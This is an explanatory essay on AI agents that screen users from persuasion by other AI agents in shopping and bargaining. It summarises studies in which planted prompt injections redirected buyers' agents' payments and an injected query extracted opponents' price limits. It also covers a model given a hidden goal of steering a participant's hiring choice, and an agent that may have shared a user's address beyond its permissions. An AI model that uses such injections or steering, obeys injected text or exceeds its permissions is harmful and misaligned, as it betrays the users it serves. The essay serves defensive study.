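# AI agents that screen their users from persuasion by other AIs

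## What a screening agent does and what it would have to know

A screening agent is an AI system that stands between a person and other AI systems and warns of, filters or restricts what those systems send. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent, a program that can search, write messages and pay on the traveller's behalf, to book a hotel room for two nights. The agent writes to a hotel, and the hotel's own agent replies that a standard room costs $140 a night, that only two are left, and that similar guests usually upgrade to the river view for another $45.

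The user here is the traveller, whose interests the first agent ought to serve. The counterpart is the hotel's agent together with the hotel. The screening agent is whatever reads the reply before the traveller acts on it. It may be a separate program, or the traveller's own agent may both screen the reply and make the booking. In that case, the reply might sway the same software that assesses it.

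Nothing in the reply is obviously wrong. The hotel may really have two rooms, which the traveller would want to know, or it may have forty. The screening agent sees the same words in either case. Whether an AI can tell such cases apart is an open question. The answer affects whether a warning helps the user, and what else can protect the user when nobody can tell.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

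This section's vocabulary comes largely from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, relies on incentives nobody could refuse, such as a threat of violence. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion, or manipulation, misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts in ways likely to worsen the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, but a seller can also manipulate a customer by playing on fear without getting the customer to believe anything untrue.

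A screening agent would need facts from outside the message to judge the hotel's two remarks. "Only two are left" is rational persuasion if it is true and deception if forty are left. It could also be accurate but misleading, if only two standard rooms are left but thirty nearly identical ones are available under another name at the same price. The remark about similar guests is closer to what El-Sayed and colleagues call social conformity pressure, which they list among manipulative strategies. But what similar people chose is sometimes real evidence. For example, a family with a baby would be glad to hear that other families take the larger room because a cot does not fit in the standard one.

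The same researchers concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Sales messages also mix the two, so a screening agent that removes the manipulative part of a message may remove useful facts with it.

Honest persuasion can hurt people too. Good arguments can persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate the harm done by the process of manipulation from the harm done by the outcome, and concentrate on the process, partly because outcomes vary from person to person. A traveller booking a room probably cares more about the outcome. A screening agent that looks only for manipulation would let through a sincere, well-argued offer of a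 room that is wrong for that traveller.

In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or the hotel's reply, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. This differs from persuasion, which gives the user or the agent good or bad reasons to weigh, because the injection succeeds when the agent obeys the text as if it came from someone entitled to give orders.

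### Three things "intent" can mean

The question of whether the hotel intends to manipulate the traveller is ambiguous. It can refer to what the hotel's owner wants, what the owner or a software supplier instructed the agent to do, or how acting on the message would affect the traveller.

A sales agent can make a false claim even when nobody wants or asks for one. Suppose an owner buys a ready-made agent and instructs it to raise the average value of a booking. The underlying language model has learned from a great deal of sales copy, and it produces the line about similar guests without any data on guests. The traveller may pay $45 a night because of that line. Conversely, an agent can have a hidden goal, an aim it pursues without disclosing it to the user, and serve that goal entirely with carefully chosen true statements.

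Even the hotel might not be able to tell where the line came from. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They point out that a single deployed agent may combine a base model, plug-ins, a retrieval system, sub-agents and stored memories of the user, with different parties responsible for different pieces, which makes it hard to tell who controlled any given decision. They also describe a financial agent that treats poorer customers worse because its makers told it to maximise efficiency, though no one intended to discriminate.

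Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Daniel Susser and co-authors, in which manipulation means influencing someone "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weak spots in how they decide. The newer paper, which Susser also co-wrote, drops the requirement of intention and defines manipulative AI output by its likely effect on the person and the means by which it produces that effect. The invented claim about similar guests could be manipulation under the newer definition, but not under the older one, because no one intended it to manipulate.

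A screening agent can apply only the newer one. It has no access to the owner's wishes and does not normally see the counterpart's instructions, which are in a private prompt. Researchers can get round this in the laboratory because they write the instructions themselves. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave one AI model a hidden goal, such as getting a participant to hire the weaker of two candidates, and set a second model, the warden, to watch the conversation and advise the participant privately. The warden could read every message but not the first model's private reasoning. Because the experimenters had chosen the goal, they could check the outcome against it, but outside the laboratory there is no known goal to check against.

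The screening agent sees the full message, but it has to estimate the message's effect, which requires knowledge about the world and about the user. To check the hotel's claims, the agent could look for the same hotel on other booking sites, or ask about a party of ten and see whether the hotel accepts. The claim about similar guests is much harder to check, since only the hotel holds the records. The agent also needs to know the user's budget, the purpose of the trip, and whether the user values a river view. It may have an advantage over the hotel here if the user has given it access to past bookings or a calendar.

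El-Sayed and colleagues note that an AI can adjust its approach after each reply, and that over a long exchange it can persuade someone in steps too small to notice. A screening agent that assesses each message separately could therefore approve every message and miss their combined effect.

### Warning, filtering and restricting

A screening agent's mildest option is to warn the user. It might add a private note telling the traveller that the hotel has offered no support for the claim about other guests, and that the standard room meets all of the traveller's requirements. Wachowiak and colleagues prefer this approach to filtering or blocking because it leaves the decision with the user. But the user still has to read the note, believe it and act on it, which can't happen if the agent books the room while the traveller is asleep.

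Filtering changes or removes what the counterpart sent before the user, or the user's agent, acts on it. It might reduce the hotel's reply to two lines, a standard room at $140 and a river view at $185. Filtering doesn't require anyone's attention, and it can protect the user's agent as well as the user. But it also removes a true and useful "only two are left" along with the sales talk. A traveller who waits until the evening and loses the room may never learn that the hotel had mentioned how few were left.

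A user can also limit what the counterpart can cause, whatever it sends. The traveller might cap spending at $160 a night and require confirmation before any upgrade. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a "Wallet" that OpenAI unveiled in November 2026, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. With a spending cap, the agent doesn't have to judge whether the hotel is honest, which is a big advantage because a screening agent can see so little. But the cap doesn't stop a counterpart from talking the agent into a poor room at $159.

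An agent can combine warnings, filters and restrictions. Warnings and filters fail when the agent misjudges a message, while restrictions fail when the user didn't know in advance what to forbid.

### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a warning or a block raised against a counterpart that is behaving honestly. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, some participants discussed the two job candidates with an AI consultant that had no hidden goal, and the warden too often mistook plain discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering. The mistake is understandable because honest and dishonest advisers both emphasize some of a candidate's qualities and pass over others, and they differ in whether the emphasis is fair. A false positive can turn the user away from a good choice, and after enough of them the user may stop reading the warnings.

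How reliable a warning is also depends on the base rate, the share of counterparts or messages that are manipulative. If almost every hotel in a market is honest, even a screening agent that rarely makes mistakes will read so many honest messages that its false alarms can outnumber the cheats it catches. A traveller who got a warning would then probably be dealing with an honest hotel. In a market full of cheats, most of the same agent's warnings would be right.

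So an experimental result does not automatically carry over to a real market. Wachowiak and colleagues made two of each participant's four conversations adversarial, which is a sensible way to get enough data on both kinds but does not estimate how often hotels or shops manipulate their customers. That frequency also depends partly on how manipulation is defined. If every remark about what similar guests do counts, manipulation is probably very common, and a screening agent could be right nearly every time and still be useless because it would put a warning on nearly every offer.

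### How far agents shop and bargain for people in late 2026

Personal agents for consumers are new. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and it was at the top of the App Store that month, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. OpenAI announced its own personal agents, called "dots", the same month (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Retailers disagree about whether to allow these agents. Amazon banned Muse, while Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*).

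Adoption figures vary widely depending on what they measure. Bisaha cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was 91% higher than on the previous Cyber Monday, but that counts people clicking on links. People who shop with AI still usually ask it for advice and then buy the product themselves. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

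Orders that agents complete themselves are growing fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention company's own merchant network, puts them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the equivalent days of 2025, so the agents' share is roughly one dollar in two thousand.

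Sellers' AI is further along. Wahba cites a report in which the consulting firm Kearney credits Amazon's shopping assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. Walmart found that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer, though people who would have spent more anyway may be more likely to use it.

Buyers' agents often don't know what their users want. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. An agent that doesn't know this is less likely to notice when a seller steers its user towards the wrong television.

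Agents have also begun to bargain for their users. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots from Matt Robb, a user who let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. They showed that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup before he realised anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on ones Robb had already given. There is no sign that the buyer did anything wrong. If Muse had been required to ask before sharing an address, Robb could have refused without anyone having to judge the buyer's motives.

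## Magentic Marketplace: sellers trying to sway buyers' agents

When a shop's AI deals with a customer's AI, the shop can try to sway the purchase without contacting the customer. In October 2025, researchers mostly at Microsoft released *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market for testing how well this works. AI "assistant agents" bought for customers, and AI "service agents" sold for Mexican restaurants and building contractors. There was no separate screening agent, so each assistant agent had to judge what the sellers wrote and also decide whom to pay.

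### How the market works

Each simulated customer starts with a request in ordinary words. One of them, Alice Babel, wants a Crispy Flautas Plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches the market and gets a list of restaurants, each with a name and a description that the restaurant supplied. The agent then messages some of them to ask about the menu, prices and seating. A restaurant's agent can reply in text and can also send an order proposal, a structured offer listing items, quantities and prices. Alice's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

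The researchers ran the market at two sizes, with 33 customers and 99 businesses or with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They generated all of the customers, menus and prices artificially, and gave only some of the businesses everything that a particular customer wanted. They then scored each purchase with a formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is what a fitting order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If Alice's order costs $10 on average, its value to her is $20. A fitting order at $9 gives her 20 × 1 − 9 = $11 of utility. An $8 order from a restaurant without the live music she asked for gives her 20 × 0 − 8 = −$8, which is $19 less.

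That is stricter than real life, where a customer who misses the band still gets dinner, but it gives the researchers a correct answer for every customer, which real shopping rarely does. It also let them check that the agents could do the job when nobody was trying to trick them. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total utility possible. The agents did worse when they had to find the businesses themselves.

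### False claims and injected instructions

To test manipulation, the researchers planted text in some businesses' descriptions, which an assistant agent reads in the search results before contacting any business. The control description only praised the food. Another version added fake credentials, including a Michelin Guide listing and a James Beard Award nomination. A third falsely claimed "50,000+ satisfied customers" and included a made-up review, and a fourth warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.

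The last two versions were prompt injections. The basic one imitated a system instruction telling customers' agents to always choose this restaurant. The strong one announced an emergency, claiming that health officials had closed one rival over E. coli and that the FBI was investigating the others for credit card fraud.

Bansal and colleagues measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulative business. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average typically stayed below 1 whatever the description claimed. Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the strong injection, which lowered the average in the restaurant market to 1.6. That figure seems to count payments to honest restaurants, because Microsoft's summary post, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes the injection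 as affecting payments to businesses that hadn't manipulated anyone.

According to the same post, prompt injection redirected every payment made by three other models, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Even fake credentials and invented popularity led the two small models to pay manipulators more. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

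Sonnet 4.5's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model can tell real credentials from fake ones. Every credential in the test was fake, and the agents couldn't check them against a source such as the Michelin Guide. An agent that ignored all credentials would have got a perfect score, but it would also have ignored a restaurant's genuine Michelin listing. To test whether an agent can tell the difference, researchers would need to add genuine credentials and count how often it treats them as fake.

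The sellers' tactics were also fixed. A real restaurant could try fifty descriptions and keep whichever sold best, so the experiment may underestimate what a persistent seller could do. The injections were crude too. Even a simple filter could probably catch a phrase like "emergency system override", but less conspicuous injections are harder to catch.

### Wording that works without being false

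Sellers may not need to lie to sway a buyer's agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an AI agent is asked to buy one of eight products, shown in two rows of four. They picked a product, gave its details and its competitors' sales to a second AI model, and told that model to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They then compared the product's share of purchases over 200 trials with the old description and 200 with the new one.

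On average, the rewrite raised the product's share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was shopping, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

A screening agent that checked descriptions for false claims would have no reason to object to a rewrite that followed the instructions. It's also unclear whether the rewrites hurt anyone. A better description might mention a feature that the shopper would want to know about, but the buying agent had no particular shopper to serve and was told to choose something that would suit "a typical person".

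The same researchers also put badges on products at random. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of an agent choosing a product from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to 8 or 9%. The agents treated advertising as a somewhat negative sign but relied on the platform's endorsement, which carried no information here. In a real shop the badge might well be informative, so relying on it is not obviously a mistake, but it gives whoever hands out the badges a lot of influence over AI shoppers.

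Sellers' tactics are hard to compare by how often they win a sale, since several win nearly every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures them in money instead. The researchers showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentences included "Only a few left in stock" and "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers". Six of the variations they tested each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest of the six, a seller could charge about $121 for a $100 product before the model became as likely to pick the rival. The two measures could also rank tactics in opposite orders. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", set against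 "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the rival product, won less often at equal prices than the scarcity claim, but it was worth one of the largest price increases.

In the earlier example, the hotel's remark that "only two are left" may sway an AI shopper less than its remark that similar guests usually upgrade. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a tag saying that only a few of a product remained either made no clear difference or slightly lowered its chances of being chosen. The upgrade remark is closer to a popularity claim. Buecheler and colleagues found that the strongest popularity claims swayed even Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text and that resisted most of their other sentences. They add that a price premium doesn't by itself prove a model irrational, since a popularity claim may carry real information.

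These effects persist in newer models. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that platform endorsements substantially raise a product's chances of being chosen and that AI-written descriptions can win significant market share.

### The advantage of answering first

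The largest bias in Microsoft's market was toward the proposal that arrived first, regardless of what sellers wrote. Bansal and colleagues found that assistant agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and often never chose the third. They estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

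The table sets the first-offer shares in Microsoft's post beside the results of the manipulation test.

| Model | False claims in descriptions | Prompt injection | First offer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some payments | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments | 100% |
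| GPT-OSS-20B | Increased payments to the manipulator | Diverted all payments | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | Increased payments to the manipulator | Diverted all payments | 100% |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every hostile message, while GPT-OSS-20B fell for nearly all of them. Yet Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer more often, 93.3% of the time. Gagan Bansal summarized this pattern in a talk at the Microsoft Research Forum as "Speed beats quality." A seller who couldn't fool Sonnet 4.5 could still make the sale by replying quickly.

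The winning message might be completely honest, with an accurate menu, a fair price and a truthful answer about the outdoor seating. The customer loses out because a better offer would have arrived a little later, which no screening agent could tell from reading the first message.

Making the agent wait before it buys would help more than any amount of scrutiny. The customer could forbid it to pay until it had three offers or ten minutes had passed, or the marketplace could hold the offers back and deliver them all at once. However, a good offer may expire during the wait.

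It's less clear how much the haste hurts customers. If the first offer meets every requirement and the others are about the same, taking it is sensible. Bansal and colleagues don't put a dollar figure on the bias alone, but they suspect it helps explain why customers ended up worse off when the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred. Total utility in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hypothesize that an agent with a long list writes to more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early, and then accepts a poor offer before a good one arrives.

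The market was also static, so nobody in it learned from experience. A customer who got the wrong meal couldn't leave a bad review, and the agent couldn't avoid that restaurant the next time. Sellers never found out that replying quickly won sales. In a real market, bad reputations might drive customers away from the worst sellers, but the others might also start competing to reply within a second. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

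### Do newer models still favour whatever comes first?

Microsoft tested models from 2025 or earlier. Several later studies have looked at order effects in newer models, but most of them concern a product's position in a list rather than the order in which offers arrive. In Microsoft's tests, the stronger models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses regardless of their position in the search results, but showed an extreme preference for the first proposal they received.

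Position did matter in the larger display that Allouah and colleagues used. All three models they tested preferred the top row, but favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 choose it about five times as often. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list.

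Later results suggest that this problem is shrinking in capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels, swapping the order of the options each time. Five models, all of them small, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to differences between the hotels. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel down from first place reduced its chance of being recommended by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, although one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort. Users might therefore get some protection by paying for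 more computation.

But a model that can compare two hotels side by side may still accept the first offer without waiting for the second. Kireyev's models saw all their options at once and could not pay early. None of these list experiments repeats Microsoft's test, in which the agent could buy before other sellers had finished replying.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 was a seller that chose how many possible buyers to talk to. It talked to 1.1 buyers on average without reasoning and 3.8 with high reasoning effort. But it didn't make good use of what it learned from the extra conversations. With high effort, it closed its deal with the buyer willing to pay most only 46.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% without reasoning. The highest opening bid usually came from the buyer with the largest budget, so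 an agent that followed that bid did well.

Moving first can also affect the price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes simulated trading in which the first offer anchored later offers. This is unsurprising for agents on the same side, which had to improve on that offer if they wanted a trade. But agents on the opposite side also opened close to it, although the rules didn't require them to. A seller who replies first may therefore benefit even when the buyer's agent waits for other offers.

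*SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later and broader test from Microsoft, has agents schedule meetings and negotiate purchases, and scores them on how much of the available value they secure for the user. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all of their tasks but often secured substantially less value than was available. Weak bargaining and haste are equally plausible explanations. Either way, the user may never find out that a better deal was available, because the agent reports that the task is done.

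## A competition of 180,000 negotiations between AI agents

The sellers in Microsoft's market used a few tactics that the researchers had written. In early 2025, a team based mostly at MIT ran a competition in which hundreds of people invented their own. Each entrant wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, and the team then had these agents bargain with one another (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*).

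### How the competition worked

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in the instructions their entrants gave them. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The final round had 197 agents and three negotiations: the price of a used chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, which made 180,098 negotiations.

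In the chair negotiation, the agents bargained only over price. The buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to the store for $40. The researchers scored each agent by how much it improved on that alternative. At a price of $90, the seller claimed $50 of value and the buyer claimed $30. If they failed to agree, neither claimed any value.

The lease and the job contract covered several issues, and each agent earned points on each one according to how much its side cared about it. That let the researchers separate value claimed, the points an agent won for itself, from value created, the points both sides won together. If a landlord cares mostly about the length of the lease and a tenant mostly about the rent, both earn more when each gives way on the other's main concern than when they split every difference. An agent that failed to reach a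 deal got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

The researchers also counted messages, and had each agent fill in a questionnaire about how fair and satisfying it found the negotiation.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. The same instructions could score high on both. The table uses the paper's regression coefficients to show how much more or less value an agent typically claimed when its instructions scored 50 points higher.

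| Negotiation | Average result | 50 points warmer, all negotiations | 50 points warmer, deals only | 50 points more dominant, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear difference |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear difference | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +28 |
| Lease | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No clear difference |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though usually on slightly worse terms than colder agents got. Warmth also went with more value created, but this advantage disappeared among completed deals because it came from losing fewer leases, not from agreeing better ones.

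These differences may not all be due to warmth, since people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written more careful ones. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations.

One of the coldest agents, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie, invent deadlines and attack its opponents. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it. In one transcript, it refused to sell a chair for less than $140, and the buyer left to buy one from a store for $120. The buyer didn't have to work out which of the seller's statements were false, because it could compare the offer with the store's price.

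A friendly agent, Therapist 2.0, was more successful. Its entrant told it to build rapport above all, and to use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible. In the published transcript, it expressed interest in the buyer's plans for the chair and sold the chair with a small cushion for $126, although the buyer had already mentioned the store's $120 chair. Unless the cushion was worth $6, the buyer would have done better to leave. A screening agent looking for hostility would have found nothing to flag, but a rule against paying more than $120 would have stopped the sale.

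Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A tenant who can't find another flat may have to keep dealing with a landlord's ruthless agent.

### Hidden plans and extracted secrets

The overall winner, NegoMate, followed instructions to reason step by step before bargaining, working through its objectives, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted, and to keep this analysis hidden. It earned the most points in the lease and job negotiations, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent.

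In a published example, NegoMate privately planned to sell the chair for no less than $100, although the store would have paid only $40. The buyer opened at $80 and paid exactly $100. Keeping such a plan private is not dishonest, and a user would want their own agent to do the same. But it means a screening agent can read every message from a counterpart without learning what the counterpart would accept.

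Another agent, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection to ask its opponents what offers they planned to make, misleading them about who would see the answer. Many disclosed their planned offers, including the last one. In the paper's example, a buyer that had just offered $100 disclosed that it would go up to $120. Inject+Voss accepted the $120, which left the buyer no better off than if it had gone to the store. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed.

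Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its counterparts, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that exploitation damages relationships. Their regression tables suggest that failed negotiations may explain much of the low ranking. Agents that reached a deal gave ratings clustered tightly around 5.7, even though the terms varied widely, so a user can't judge a deal by an agent's satisfaction with it.

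GPT-4o-mini may have been unusually easy to trick. The researchers also told every agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely entirely on the entrant's advice, which may have made the agents more obedient. But newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks such as disputing a bill or selling a bicycle for a user. When the other side's message contained an injected instruction, the models followed it 5% to 57% of the time.

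### What a leaked limit costs

Suppose a seller won't accept less than $60 for a lamp and a buyer won't pay more than $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $40 of surplus to divide. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*.

The Nash bargaining solution, a common benchmark in game theory, gives the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that price is $80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At $90 it would be 30 × 10 = 300. The table compares the equal split at $80 with what could happen if one side learned the other's limit and exploited it fully.

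| What leaks | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| The buyer's $100 ceiling | $99 | $1 | $39 |
| The seller's $60 floor | $61 | $39 | $1 |

The total is $40 each time, but who gets nearly all of it depends on the leak. The buyer can lose $19 even if no one lies, and a $100 spending cap wouldn't prevent that, because $99 is under the cap.

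Protecting a user therefore involves checking what the user's agent sends as well as what it receives. If a seller asks about the buyer's budget, a screening agent can't easily tell whether the seller wants to suggest a suitable lamp or charge as much as possible. But the user can tell the agent which facts are secret, and blocking the $100 figure then requires much less information than judging the seller's honesty.

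Secrecy has a drawback, since a travel agent who doesn't know the budget may waste time suggesting hotels the user can't afford. Developers also have to decide how wary their agents should be in general. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is weighing how suspicious its agents should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

Liu's results suggest that many models are bad at keeping secrets. The models disclosed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu tried to fix such failures on one model, but neither different instructions nor a guard written in code substantially raised the share of negotiations that ended correctly without breaching the user's limits, permissions or confidences.

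An agent can also reveal its user's limit without stating it in any message. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, so the second increase ($100) is 40% of the first ($250). If the insurer assumes that this pattern will continue, it can add the remaining increases of $40, $16 and so on, and estimate that the offers will level off at about $3,017. The paper proposes adding carefully chosen random variation to the offers, which makes the budget harder to infer.

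Even the way an agent talks about its user may reveal how much the user would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) uses the term "preference leakage" for cases where a seller learns this without either side explicitly disclosing it. For example, an agent shopping for headphones might mention that its user flies every week and hates noise, which helps the seller find the right pair but also suggests that the user would pay more.

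### Do AI sellers exploit what they learn?

The lamp example assumes a seller that fully exploits the leak. Liu built the same assumption into the test by programming the counterpart to offer exactly the user's limit once it learned that limit, and then to hold that price. A simple rule-based agent that normally secured 70% of the available surplus got none after Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit. Liu designed this as a worst case and says it is harsher than the behaviour of current AI counterparts.

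Current models can do worse with more information. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against copies of themselves over cheap groceries. When only the seller had information about the other side's limit, the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the surplus. In the lamp example, the price would be about $72 to $77, which is better for the buyer than an even split.

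The uninformed agents seem to have benefited from not knowing which offers were unreasonable. They opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, that agents could accurately work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals.

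I wouldn't count on this to protect a user for long.

A seller can train its agent to bargain harder. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest. Inject+Voss needed no training, since its instructions told it to accept the best offer that the other agent disclosed.

### Losses without a hostile counterpart

Users can also lose money because their own agents bargain badly. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, in simulated negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. It was told to get the lowest possible price and to reveal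 its budget only if necessary.

The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 was selling, three weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid as the buyer. On a $30,000 car, 2% is $600, which the seller can gain without deceiving anyone.

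One way to assign responsibility for a loss is to ask whether it would have happened with an honest counterpart. Zhu and colleagues can't answer this directly, because they told every selling agent to maximise its profit and included no neutral seller for comparison. Liu's design suits the question better because it repeats each situation with a cooperative counterpart and with several kinds of pressure. Still, the failures Zhu and colleagues describe give some indication of the answer.

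Overspending is mainly a failure of the user's agent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, did so in 2.7% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. The seller may have pushed for that price, but the agent had been given its budget and could have refused. A payment system that enforced the budget would have blocked the purchase, however persuasive the seller was.

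Agents with generous budgets also tended to settle early, accepting a price once it was affordable instead of pushing for a better one. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer with very little money can't complete a purchase without a large discount. If some of it reflects weak bargaining, a user could give the agent a lower budget than they can afford, though the agent might then miss a good offer just above that limit.

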